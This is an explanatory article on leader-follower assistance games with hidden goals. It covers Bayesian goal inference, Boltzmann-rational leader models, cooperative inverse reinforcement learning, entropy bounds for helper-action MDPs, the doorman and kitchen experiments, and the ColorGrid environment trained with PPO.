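# Leader-follower games with hidden goals: how an assistant infers and adapts to a partner whose objective it cannot observe

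## The problem: helping a partner whose goal you cannot see

A leader-follower game with a hidden goal is a cooperative game in which two agents receive the same payoff, but only one of them knows what earns it. Researchers use such games to study assistance, where a robot or program has to work out what a person wants while it is already helping.

*ColorGrid* (2025) is a test environment for learning assistants in which two agents move around a grid of red, blue and green blocks and collect a block by stepping onto it. Blocks of one colour add a point and blocks of the other two subtract one, and both agents receive every gain or loss, whoever collected the block. Only the first agent knows which colour adds points, so the second has to infer it by watching where the first one goes. If the first agent walks past two blue blocks to reach a red one, the second has good reason to start collecting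 red blocks too, preferably those at the far end of the grid. The valuable colour can also switch without warning.

The *leader* is the agent that knows what counts as success, and it usually represents a human. The other agent is the *follower*, also called the assistant or helper. The *hidden goal* determines what counts as success, and only the leader observes it. Because the two agents share a payoff, the follower gains nothing by competing with the leader, and the leader gains nothing by keeping the goal secret, so the only difficulty is the follower's missing information. The follower can hold a *belief*, which is a probability for each goal the leader might have, and revise it after every move the leader makes.

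### A decision problem with one hidden part

The mathematical model builds on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly in an uncertain world. An MDP has a set of states (in the block game, the positions of the agents and the blocks) and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and a reward function gives the expected reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

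An agent in a Markov decision process (MDP) always knows which state it is in. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) drops that assumption. Its example is a robot in an office building where one corridor junction looks much like another. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives only clues to the state. If it acted on the latest clue alone, it would do the same thing at every junction that looked the same. So it keeps a probability for every state it might be in, and chooses its actions from these probabilities, which are called its belief. If the belief is computed correctly, nothing else in the robot's history would help it do better.

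Kaelbling and colleagues also point out that a POMDP doesn't treat information-gathering actions as a separate category, since in general every action both changes the world and yields information. Moving forward may reveal a dead end, and stopping to ask the way takes time. Similarly, a follower that picks up a block it isn't sure the leader wants is both working on the task and testing a guess about the goal.

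Assistance is a POMDP in which unusually little is hidden. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), the follower sees the state of the world and every action the leader takes, but not the leader's goal. The paper calls this a hidden-goal MDP. It amounts to a set of ordinary MDPs, one for each possible goal, and the follower doesn't know which one it is in. Its task would be ordinary planning if it knew the goal, which it has to infer from the leader's actions.

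### Updating the belief

Bayes' rule says how to use those clues. When the leader takes action *a* in state *s*, the follower revises its belief in each goal *g*:

new belief in *g* ∝ old belief in *g* × P(*a* | *s*, *g*)

The last term is the probability that a leader with goal *g* would have taken that action. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the follower multiplies the terms for each goal and then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

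Suppose the leader wants either red or blue, and the follower initially assigns a probability of 0.7 to blue and 0.3 to red. The leader stands between a red block on its left and a blue block on its right, and steps left. The follower assumes that a leader who wants red would step left 80% of the time, and a leader who wants blue only 20%. Multiplying each initial probability by the matching likelihood gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for red and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for blue. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of 0.63 for red and 0.37 for blue. The follower now thinks red is more likely, and a second step left, with the same likelihoods, would raise the probability of red to 0.87.

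If the leader had walked straight ahead, a move equally likely under either goal, the belief would not have changed. Some situations therefore reveal much more about the goal than others. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) calls states in which different goals call for different actions "critical decision points".

People seem to reason about one another in a similar way, which psychologists call inverse planning. An observer uses a rough model of how a sensible person pursues a goal to work backwards from an action to the likely goal behind it. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, such models can closely match the judgements people make about others' preferences and beliefs.

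### How rational is the leader?

The 80% and the 20% had to come from somewhere. They come from the *leader model*, the follower's assumption about how likely each action is under each goal. Assuming a flawless leader is dangerous, because one slip would give the true goal a probability of zero, and no later evidence could revive it. Assuming a leader who acts at random is useless, because then no action reveals anything. The usual choice lies in between and goes by the name of the *Boltzmann-rational* model:

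P(*a* | *s*, *g*) = exp(β · Q(*s*, *a*; *g*)) / Σ exp(β · Q(*s*, *a′*; *g*))

Q, the value of an action, is the payoff to expect from taking it and then continuing to act well, given the goal. The sum runs over all the actions *a′* open to the leader. Better actions are more likely, and the probability of a mistake shrinks exponentially with the payoff it loses, at a rate set by the rationality parameter β. When β is zero, the leader picks at random. As β grows without limit, the leader takes only the best action. If several actions tie for best, the leader chooses evenly among them, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) spells out.

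In the example above, suppose a step towards the correct colour is worth one point more than a step away from it. The follower again starts with a probability of 0.3 on red and sees the leader take one step to the left.

| β | P(left), goal red | P(left), goal blue | Belief in red afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

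The step is the same in every row, but the assumption about the leader differs, and that determines whether the follower still favours blue or is nearly sure of red. A follower that overestimates how carefully the leader acts will draw firm conclusions from a careless step.

Most work nevertheless treats β as a constant. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which covers learning from people's choices between AI outputs, proposes lowering β for choices that a cognitive bias has probably distorted. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) have the follower estimate β along with the goal in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. Their robot predicts where people will walk. In their running example, a grocery store, it holds a joint belief over the item a shopper is heading for and three possible values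 of β. Erratic steps are evidence for a low β, so the robot's predictions spread out instead of concentrating on the wrong shelf.

Estimating β does not fix every problem with the model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which traces the formula to Luce's work in 1959, notes that it captures an inability to optimise but does not model learning or exploration. A leader who is still finding out what it wants will depart from the formula in ways that no single β can describe. A more important gap for assistance is that Q is usually the value of acting alone, whereas the leader here has a helper.

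### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that must help a person without being able to see the person's goal. The paper sets out to improve inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is optimal or close to it. It identifies two problems with using this method to give robots the right objectives. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee each morning and adopts that person's reward function will try to get coffee for itself. This has a simple fix, which is to make the robot's objective the human's payoff, whatever that turns out to be. The second, deeper problem is that the method assumes the person is just doing the task efficiently, which is a poor way to teach it. A person who wanted the robot to learn would slow down,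 explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are.

They modeled the problem as a game, which they named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Later work, including that of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, calls it an *assistance game*. It has the states, transitions and rewards of an MDP, with separate sets of actions for the human and the robot. The reward also depends on a parameter θ that represents the hidden goal, such as a target location or how much the human prefers one thing to another. At the start, θ is drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value. At every step, both players observe the state, act, see each other's actions and receive the same reward.

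Assistance games differ from hidden-goal MDPs in how they model the human leader. Fern and colleagues treat the leader as part of the environment, with a fixed way of behaving that the follower has to learn and predict. In an assistance game, the leader is a player who can consider what the follower will infer from an action and give up some immediate reward to improve that inference.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any mix. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02 together, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that interprets this as the choice of someone working alone will conclude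 that the human favours staples, probably by a wide margin, and will make 90 of them, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. By making one of each, the human loses 0.02 on the first two items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), whereas a human working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

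The example shows that the best behaviour for a leader with a follower can differ from the best behaviour for a leader alone. It is less informative about real users, because the best joint strategy assumes that the two players coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ, and people do not do this with their machines. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both parties to follow an agreed policy is infeasible in practice.

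### What it costs not to know

Researchers quantify the follower's ignorance by comparing the follower with an *oracle*, an imaginary assistant that knows the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac observe that when an oracle replaces the follower, the two players become one planner that chooses both actions. *Regret* is the payoff lost relative to a stated benchmark, most commonly the oracle.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this kind of regret to test what a follower should assume about its leader. A simulated human steered a robot across a grid, and the robot then acted alone on what it had inferred. Regret was lowest when the robot expected the human to be moderately rational. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfect rationality, many goals predicted the same route, so the human could not signal which was the true one.

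Regret figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same benchmark. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) defines "assistance regret" relative to the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight, where the assistant still sees only the human's actions. Players could match this benchmark and still do worse than an oracle that knows the human's goal.

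The *exploration cost*, one source of regret, is the payoff a follower can expect to lose by acting before it knows the goal. In the block game, with three equally likely colours, a randomly chosen block gains one point with probability 1/3 and loses one with probability 2/3, an average loss of 1/3 of a point. A follower that stands still loses no points, but it misses the points an oracle would collect in that time. For immediate payoff alone, a block is worth taking only when the follower thinks its colour is more than 50% likely to be the right one.

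### Two meanings of "leader"

In the older usage from economics and game theory, the leader in a Stackelberg game is the player who commits to an action first, and the follower responds after seeing it. The definition doesn't depend on what either player knows, and sometimes the leader is the one who must infer the follower's objective. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025), the leader doesn't know the follower's costs and chooses its moves so that the follower's responses will reveal them. *Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games* (Hu, Ralston and colleagues, 2025) studies a hostile version, in which the leader tries to expose an adversary's intent and the adversary randomizes its movements to obscure it.

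In a hidden-goal game, the leader is the agent that knows the goal, regardless of who moves first. The order of commitment matters less when the players share a payoff. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that in games of common interest, the best equilibrium is also the Stackelberg equilibrium for each player, so neither can gain at the other's expense by committing first.

### Four questions to ask of any such game

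What the follower can learn depends on what it observes. The assistant in Fern and colleagues' work normally sees each of its partner's actions. If it sees only the resulting change in the world, it has to add up the probabilities of all the actions that could have caused that change, and the evidence may be weaker. The assistant in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' work also sees the payoff after each round, so it can learn from its own mistakes.

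In the original assistance game θ is fixed, so evidence about it never goes out of date. If the goal can switch, a follower that is confident in the old goal may adapt too slowly. Suppose a follower assigns probability 0.999 to red and updates as if the goal were permanent. At the 80–20 odds above, it must see five steps towards blue before it gives the two goals roughly equal probability. In *ColorGrid* the goal switches with a probability of about 2% at each step, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow a new preference in every round.

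Learning the leader's goal can require an action that lowers the payoff in the short term. Both agents share the loss because their payoff is common, but one of them has to take the action. The human does so when she makes a paperclip she does not quite want in order to teach the robot her preferences. A follower does so when it tries a block it is unsure about. If the follower instead steers the leader into a situation where the leader's choice reveals the goal, it shifts part of the sacrifice to the leader.

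Finally, versions of the problem differ in whether the two may communicate. *ColorGrid* rules out messages on the grounds that in work such as elder care, a new task may be too urgent to describe in detail. Fern and colleagues leave questions out of their experiments but expect their framework to handle them as another kind of action that takes time.

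## Opening doors: inferring a fixed goal from a person's moves

In the doorman game, a person crosses a grid of 49 squares to fetch something, such as wood, food or gold. Every square has four doors, and an open door closes after one time step, so a door must be opened for each square she enters. An assistant can open doors for her, but it sees only where she goes, not what she wants. It saves her effort only when it opens a door she is willing to walk through. If it opens the wrong one, she opens another herself and loses nothing.

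Fern and colleagues used this game in their 2014 article to test a general theory of assistance. Its model dates from a 2006 paper by Fern and colleagues, who called it an assistant POMDP. Fern and Tadepalli renamed it the hidden-goal MDP and proved the main theorems in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010). *AssistanceZero* (2025) lists it as one of the two original forms of the assistance game, alongside cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

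### The hidden-goal decision process

A hidden-goal MDP has a set of world states *S*, a finite set of goals *G*, and separate sets of actions for the leader and the follower. The follower's actions usually include doing nothing. The transition and reward functions may both depend on the goal. An episode starts with a state and a goal drawn at random from separate distributions. The two agents then take turns, one action each, until one of them reaches the goal or time runs out.

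The model also includes the leader's policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state for each goal. This policy may be a poor one, and it does not depend on earlier moves or on the follower's beliefs. The follower's policy needs memory because a move the leader made ten steps ago may still be the best clue to her goal. The follower must choose actions that maximise the expected total reward, given π and the distribution over goals.

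### Why the best help is hard to compute

Fern and Tadepalli proved that, in the worst case, this problem is not much easier than a general POMDP, even though only the person's goal is hidden and it stays fixed during an episode.

Their result uses two standard classes of problem. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Quickly" and "moderate" mean that the time or memory is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem.) PSPACE includes all of NP and, most researchers believe, much harder problems. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete for POMDPs in general,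 but only NP-complete for POMDPs in which the outcome of every action is certain. For hidden-goal MDPs, it is PSPACE-complete even when outcomes are certain.

The proof converts a logical statement into an assistance problem. Take the statement "for every *x* there is a *y* such that (*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or not *y*)", where *x* and *y* are each true or false. The leader secretly picks one of the two clauses as her goal and sets *x* by tossing a coin. The follower sees the result and sets *y*, and both receive a reward of 1 if the secret clause is true. A follower that always sets *y* to the opposite of *x* makes both clauses true, so it earns the reward without knowing the goal. If the statement were false, some outcome of the coin toss would leave at least one clause false whatever the follower did. That clause would sometimes be the secret one, so the expected reward would be below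 1. The follower can therefore guarantee a reward of 1 exactly when the statement is true. Deciding whether longer statements of this kind are true, with "for every" and "there is" alternating many times, is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

The world itself is deterministic, so the randomness in this problem comes from the leader's moves. If the state and the goal fully determined those moves, the whole problem would be a deterministic POMDP and would be in NP. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar boundary for a planner that must do well in the worst of several possible environments. That problem is PSPACE-complete when transitions are random, even if the planner sees the state perfectly, but NP-complete when transitions and observations are deterministic, even if the planner can't see the state perfectly.

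This hardness result has little bearing on ordinary assistance, where people usually move towards what they want and so give the assistant evidence of their goals. Fern and colleagues call the problems in the proof "quite pathological", because the assistant can learn nothing about the leader's goal from her coin tosses until it is too late to help.

### Offers that cost nothing to refuse

The helper-action MDP restricts the model to make the leader more predictable and the follower less dangerous. For each action the leader can take, the follower has a helper action that offers it to her. In the doorman game, the follower offers to open a particular door. In each state, the leader finds certain actions acceptable given her goal. If she is offered one of them, she takes it, and both agents gain a bonus of 1. Otherwise she chooses an acceptable action of her own, and the offer has no further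 effect.

An oracle would earn the bonus at every step, so the follower's regret is the number of offers the leader refuses. Finding the policy with the highest expected reward is still PSPACE-complete, this time because the random events can come from the world, but a simple rule has a strong guarantee.

Under this rule, the follower keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the leader has done, each with its original probability. For each possible offer, it adds up the probabilities of the listed goals under which the leader would accept it, then makes the offer with the largest total. The rule is myopic, meaning it considers only the next step.

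When the leader refuses an offer and does something else instead, the total probability *M* of the goals on the list falls by at least half. The refusal removes every goal for which she would have accepted. If those goals made up at least half of *M*, at most half is left. If they made up less than half, the only goals that can stay are ones for which the action she took instead is acceptable. Those goals cannot have a larger total than the goals for which the offer was acceptable, or the follower would have offered that action, so less than half of *M* is left.

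Every refusal therefore at least halves the total. It starts at 1, so after *n* refusals it is at most 2⁻ⁿ. The true goal *g* always stays on the list, so its own probability *P*(*g*) cannot exceed 2⁻ⁿ. It follows that

*n* ≤ log₂(1/*P*(*g*))

Averaging over the goals gives the main bound:

expected refusals ≤ Σ *P*(*g*) · log₂(1/*P*(*g*))

The right-hand side is the *entropy* of the goal distribution, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. With eight equally likely goals, it is log₂ 8 = 3, so the leader refuses at most three offers, whichever goal she has. With four goals of probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, she refuses at most one, two, three and three offers respectively. Weighted by probability, these limits average 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75.

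The bound does not depend on the size of the world or the length of the episode. With a thousand equally likely goals, there would be at most nine refusals, even over a very long walk. Fern and Tadepalli find the entropy a satisfying limit because it is also the least information, on average, that the leader would have to send to tell the follower her goal.

No rule can do much better in every case. One example is a path that forks repeatedly, with one of |*G*| equally likely goals at the end of each branch. At each fork the true goal is as likely to lie to the left as to the right, so any follower makes the wrong offer half the time. The path has log₂ |*G*| forks, so the expected regret is at least half of log₂ |*G*|. For eight goals, that is at least 1.5 refusals on average, compared with the guarantee of at most 3. Fern and Tadepalli left this gap as an open problem.

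In practice the follower may have the wrong probabilities. If it uses a distribution *P′* when the true one is *P*, the same proof limits the refusals for goal *g* to log₂(1/*P′*(*g*)). The average is then at most the entropy of *P* plus a penalty:

KL(*P* ‖ *P′*) = Σ *P*(*g*) · log₂(*P*(*g*)/*P′*(*g*))

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree. In the example with four goals, a follower that wrongly treats them as equally likely has a bound of 2 instead of 1.75, a penalty of 0.25. If it instead gives the most likely goal a probability of 1/8 and the two least likely 1/4 and 1/2, the bound rises to 2.625. A follower that knows nothing about the leader's habits can always start from equal probabilities, which guarantees at most log₂ |*G*| refusals.

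The myopic rule is optimal when the leader has only one acceptable action for each state and goal. The follower's offer then doesn't affect where she goes next or what the follower learns, so planning ahead has no benefit. But in the doorman game, two routes can be equally short, and an open door may lead her to choose one over the other. In a layout that Fern and Tadepalli work through, an assistant that follows the best policy from the bottom left square is refused at most once, while one that begins by opening the door to the right may be refused twice. Finding the policy with the fewest refusals in the worst case is NP-complete for problems of this kind, where the world is deterministic and the number of acceptable actions is limited.

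### Building a working assistant

People make mistakes and help can get in the way, so Fern and colleagues built their assistant for the general hidden-goal model. The assistant needs a leader model before anyone uses it. For each goal, the program calculates the value of every action to a person with no assistant. The Boltzmann formula then turns these values into probabilities, giving a prior that favours sensible behaviour.

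The assistant then revises this prior by treating it as a number of imaginary past observations and adding the real ones to them. Suppose two routes are equally short, and the prior counts as ten imaginary choices, five for each. If the user takes the upper route the next ten times, the estimated probability of that route rises from 0.5 to 15/20, or 0.75. The assistant can therefore be useful from the start and still learn a particular person's habits.

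During an episode, the assistant updates its belief about the goal after each of the user's moves by Bayes' rule. It then has to choose an action. For each goal *g*, it computes *Q_g*(*s*, *a*), the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and helping as well as possible from then on, if *g* were known to be the goal. It averages these values according to its belief:

value of *a* = Σ *P*(*g* | moves so far) · *Q_g*(*s*, *a*)

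This is the *QMDP heuristic*, which can find an action that helps with several goals at once. Suppose an assistant assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three dishes a cook might be making. Fetching an ingredient saves her one action if the dish needs it and adds one if it doesn't. Counting only that immediate effect, fetching chocolate, which only the first dish needs, has an expected value of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Fetching butter, which the first two dishes need, has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The assistant should therefore fetch the butter, even though it is unsure which dish she is making.

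*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) tested the same heuristic, QMDP, on a robot arm that people steered with a joystick to pick up a bite of food. The robot turned the fork and moved towards all the bites before it had inferred which one the person wanted. A rival method, which assisted only once its estimated confidence in a single goal passed a threshold, took 29.4 seconds on average to reach that threshold and assisted for only 31% of the time. In both the feeding task and a simpler grasping task, people reached their goals faster and with less joystick input when the robot used QMDP, but they preferred it only in the feeding task.

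QMDP's weakness is that it values actions as if the follower will know the goal after one more step, so a follower using it would never give up reward to ask a question. Fern and colleagues argue that this often does little harm, since the leader's moves soon reveal her goal. QMDP also depends on an accurate belief about the goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares it with a follower that picks one goal at random from its belief and pursues that. QMDP was safer when the quickest route to the most likely goal would have made another likely goal unreachable. In the one problem where the inferred goals were wrong, QMDP failed, and the random choice sometimes helped.

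Solving a separate decision problem for every goal can take too long, so Fern and colleagues also tried a shortcut called policy rollout. The program simulates one action by the assistant, lets a simulated user finish the task alone, and averages the results over many runs. They could add a shallow search to either heuristic. The program samples a goal from its belief, samples the user's next move, updates the belief as it would after a real move, and repeats this for a few steps before applying the heuristic. This lets the program choose an action for what it will reveal, but the computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

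### Doors, recipes and folders

Twelve graduate students in computer science played the doorman game at Oregon State University. In each trial the program gave the player a goal, chose one of two versions of the assistant at random, and started her from the central square. The version that used rollouts saved 55% of the actions, and the version that used values solved in advance for a fixed leader model saved 51%. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an oracle would have saved 78%. The oracle could not save 100% because the player always had to open the first door herself.

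Fern and colleagues had no recordings of people playing without help, so they measured the savings against the fewest actions an unaided player would need. Real players sometimes take longer routes, so the true savings were probably larger. Players said they liked that the assistant tolerated roundabout routes, and it saved about half of the actions even on those.

To find out whether looking further ahead would help, Fern and colleagues simulated users from the recorded behaviour of the real ones.

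| Game and users | Assistant | Actions saved | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorman, people | Rollouts | 55% | 0.056 |
| Doorman, people | Values solved in advance | 51% | 0.002 |
| Doorman, simulated | Rollouts, no search | 54% | 0.031 |
| Doorman, simulated | Search 2 steps ahead, 1 sample | 59% | 0.097 |
| Doorman, simulated | Search 3 steps ahead, 2 samples | 62% | 2.61 |
| Kitchen, people | Rollouts | 64% | 0.013 |
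| Kitchen, people | Values solved in advance | 54% | 0.013 |
| Kitchen, simulated | Rollouts, no search | 64% | 0.013 |
| Kitchen, simulated | Search 2 steps ahead, 2 samples | 65% | 0.190 |

In the doorman game, the deepest search raised the savings from 54% to 62% but took more than 80 times as long. Even that gain is probably overstated, because the search drew its imagined moves from the same policy that controlled the simulated users, and its forecasts would be less accurate with a real person.

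The kitchen game is a harder test because the user cannot ignore the assistant's mistakes. She has to prepare one of eight dishes from ingredients on two shelves. The assistant can open shelves, fetch, mix, heat and bake, and it can take several actions in a row. If it fetches the wrong ingredient, she has to put it back. Fern and colleagues did not let the assistant pour anything into the bowl, since nobody could undo that.

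In the kitchen, the assistant that used rollouts saved 64% of the actions. The one that used values solved in advance saved 54% and tended to wait until its belief strongly favoured one dish. This is probably because the solved values are calculated on the assumption that help will be perfect later, so waiting seems to lose little. Rollouts are calculated on the assumption that the user will finish alone, so the assistant treats each moment as its last chance to help. In the 2006 trial, with seven recipes, Fern and colleagues had found savings of only about 40% and no significant difference between their two methods. Most of the recipes shared ingredients, so the user's early moves revealed little, and the assistant often stayed idle because it risked fetching the wrong thing.

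The third test used records from ordinary office work. Bao, Herlocker and Dietterich had built a program that suggested three folders whenever someone opened or saved a file. It took the user straight to the first, and the other two were one click away. The program made its suggestions only once each time, and it considered only folders the user had visited before and their parent folders. Fern and colleagues' assistant instead revised its suggestions whenever the user ignored them, and it gave all 226 folders some probability.

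On 810 recorded requests, a simulated user who always took the shortest route needed an average of 1.37 clicks with the original program. The average fell to 1.34 with new suggestions after each refusal, to 1.32 with the longer list of folders, and to 1.23 with both changes together. The standard Windows dialogue took about 2.6 clicks, so the original program accounted for most of the improvement.

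### Where the guarantees stop

The folder experiment shows what can go wrong when the list of goals is incomplete. In the theorem, a goal that the follower wrongly considers impossible has *P′*(*g*) = 0, which makes the KL penalty infinite. The follower may rule out every goal it knows and still receive refusals. Bayes' rule and QMDP have the same weakness, since neither can give weight to a goal that is not on the list. Fern and colleagues say they do not know how an assistant could learn the list from observation, and they suggest that designers write down as many goals as they can. But a very long list is impractical for QMDP, which needs a solution for each goal. The entropy bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals, but solving for each of the roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in *AssistanceZero* is infeasible. The PSPACE result doesn't depend on having a list, because removing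 the list cannot make the general problem easier.

The entropy bound also fails if the goal can change within an episode, as it does in ColorGrid. The follower may already have crossed off the goal that the leader now adopts, and the proof has no step that restores it. If the leader announced each change, the follower could start again with a full list, and an episode with *k* changes would involve at most (*k* + 1) · log₂ |*G*| refusals. In informal trials before the 2006 study, Fern and colleagues saw users switch goals partway through, so they assigned goals in the experiment itself. The savings they measured in the two games therefore apply to users who keep an assigned goal.

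A related assumption is that the leader accepts every offer that suits her goal. Some doorman players instead kept to a fixed path, whichever door the assistant opened. An assistant using the myopic rule would misread such a refusal and might eliminate the true goal. The working assistant handles such refusals better because its leader model gives unexpected moves a low probability instead of ruling them out.

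If mistakes do harm, the effect on the theorem depends on whether they can be undone. Suppose the leader needs one action to undo a refused offer, and nothing else changes. Refusals still halve the list, so the expected loss relative to an oracle is at most twice the entropy. But the follower may now be worse than no follower. With eight equally likely dishes that each begin with a different ingredient, a first guess saves an action one time in eight and wastes one the other seven times. A single irreversible mistake can ruin the episode, so counting refusals no longer limits the loss. In the block-building task of *MindZero* (2026), a helper that settles on the wrong goal too early can incur a large penalty.

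In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kim, Ballyk and colleagues (2026) derive a different guarantee for a robot that loses something at every step it spends pursuing the wrong goal. A decoder produces noisy guesses about a person's goal from her brain signals, and the robot pursues whichever of the *K* goals is most likely given the guesses so far. After *t* guesses, its probability of pursuing the wrong goal is at most (*K* − 1) · *e*^(−Γ*t*), where Γ measures how quickly the guesses separate the two goals that are hardest to tell apart. If Γ is above zero, this probability shrinks fast enough to keep the robot's total loss, called regret, below a fixed limit however long the task lasts. If two goals produce the same pattern of guesses, Γ is zero and the regret grows in proportion to time. In the helper-action model, confusing two goals that the follower can never tell apart adds no regret, because both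 goals must lead the leader to accept the same offers.

In simulations by Kim and colleagues, five decoders that each identified the goal correctly half the time produced regrets ranging from 22.7 to 162.6 over 600 steps, depending on which goals they confused. Kim and colleagues also compared two decoders of real brain recordings that had been equally accurate on the data used to choose between them. On new data, one led to a regret of 11.3 and the other to 108.8. Their accuracy on the new data also differed, at 48% and 35%, so the simulations are better evidence that the pattern of errors matters independently of accuracy.

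## ColorGrid: a learning follower, a changing goal and costly mistakes

The guarantee for the doorman's assistant holds when the goal stays fixed and a wrong offer does no harm. In *ColorGrid*, the goal changes during play and the score drops by a point for each wrong block. The follower also starts without a model of the leader, so it has to learn from experience that the leader's behaviour carries information about the goal.

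The grid is 32 squares by 32, and blocks fill a tenth of it, with about 34 of each colour. When an agent takes a block, a new one of the same colour appears in a random empty square. Agents move one square at a time, up, down, left or right. A good follower would head for a nearby block of the right colour that the leader isn't about to take.

At each step, the environment has a 1 in 32 chance of redrawing the valuable colour from the three. One draw in three picks the current colour again, so the chance of a change at each step is 2/3 × 1/32, or 2.08%. On average, a draw happens every 32 steps and a change every 48. The designers wanted the leader to have time to reach a block of the new colour before the next draw, and 32 steps are enough to get halfway across the grid.

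Earlier test environments lacked this combination. In Goal Cycle, agents have to find the hidden order in which to visit a set of tiles, but the order never changes within an episode. In the Watch-And-Help challenge, the helper first watches a complete demonstration of a household task and then helps with the same task in a new episode. In ColorGrid, the follower has to help while it is still learning what the leader wants, and it has to learn this again when the goal changes.

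### How the follower learns

*ColorGrid* trains its agents with independent PPO. PPO stands for proximal policy optimisation, a standard method of reinforcement learning. The agent plays for a while with its current policy, while a second network estimates how much reward to expect from each state. If an action leads to more reward than that estimate, it has a positive *advantage*, *A*, and PPO makes it more likely in future. If it leads to less, PPO makes it less likely. Let *r* be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO adjusts the policy to maximise the average of

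min(*r* · *A*, clip(*r*, 0.8, 1.2) · *A*)

where "clip" replaces any *r* below 0.8 with 0.8 and any *r* above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose the agent had a 25% chance of stepping left, did so, and earned more than expected. Raising that chance to 30% improves the score, but raising it further adds nothing until the agent has played again with the new policy. This stops the agent from rebuilding its whole behaviour around a few lucky steps.

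"Independent" means that each agent has its own networks and treats the other agent as part of its surroundings, like the blocks. In other versions of PPO, the agents can share a network during training. The ColorGrid experiments don't use these versions because the leader and the follower have different information and roles.

Both agents see the whole grid as five maps, one for each colour of block and one for each agent. The leader also receives three numbers that mark the valuable colour, while the follower receives three zeros. Neither agent's input includes the reward, so during play the follower can't check whether the block it just took was the right one. The leader's behaviour is its only evidence of which colour is valuable.

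A single view of the grid contains very little of that evidence, because a block disappears when the leader takes it. The follower's network therefore includes an LSTM (long short-term memory), a component that carries information from one step to the next. In principle, the LSTM could learn to store the colour of the last block the leader took.

In some experiments the network has a further task during training, which is to predict the valuable colour. The trainer knows the true colour and penalises bad predictions by adding an *auxiliary loss* to the quantity that training minimises:

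total loss = PPO loss − κ · log(probability given to the true colour)

The weight κ is normally 0.2. A network that gives the true colour a probability of 1/3 adds 0.2 × 1.10 = 0.22 to its loss, and one that gives it 0.9 adds only 0.02. The prediction is meant to make the layers that both tasks share represent the goal, so that the policy can use it. The prediction itself doesn't feed into the choice of action. The method needs true goal labels only during training. With a simulated leader they are available automatically, but a human leader would have to supply them.

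### The price of a guess

The first experiment changes the average score from exploring by varying the reward for a right block. A wrong block always loses one point. A random block is right one time in three, so when a right block earns *R* points, a random one is worth (*R* − 2)/3 on average. A follower that thinks a colour is right with probability *p* should expect *pR* − (1 − *p*) points from a block of that colour, which is positive only if *p* exceeds 1/(*R* + 1).

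| Right / wrong block | Average value of a random block | Belief needed to break even | What the trained follower did |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 / −1 | +2/3 | 1/5 | Took every block |
| +2 / −1 | 0 | 1/3 | Took mostly right blocks, and some wrong ones |
| +1 / −1 | −1/3 | 1/2 | Took no blocks |

In this experiment, the leader had already learned to play well and its policy was fixed. The follower learned from scratch, with no auxiliary loss. It used the leader's behaviour only in the middle case.

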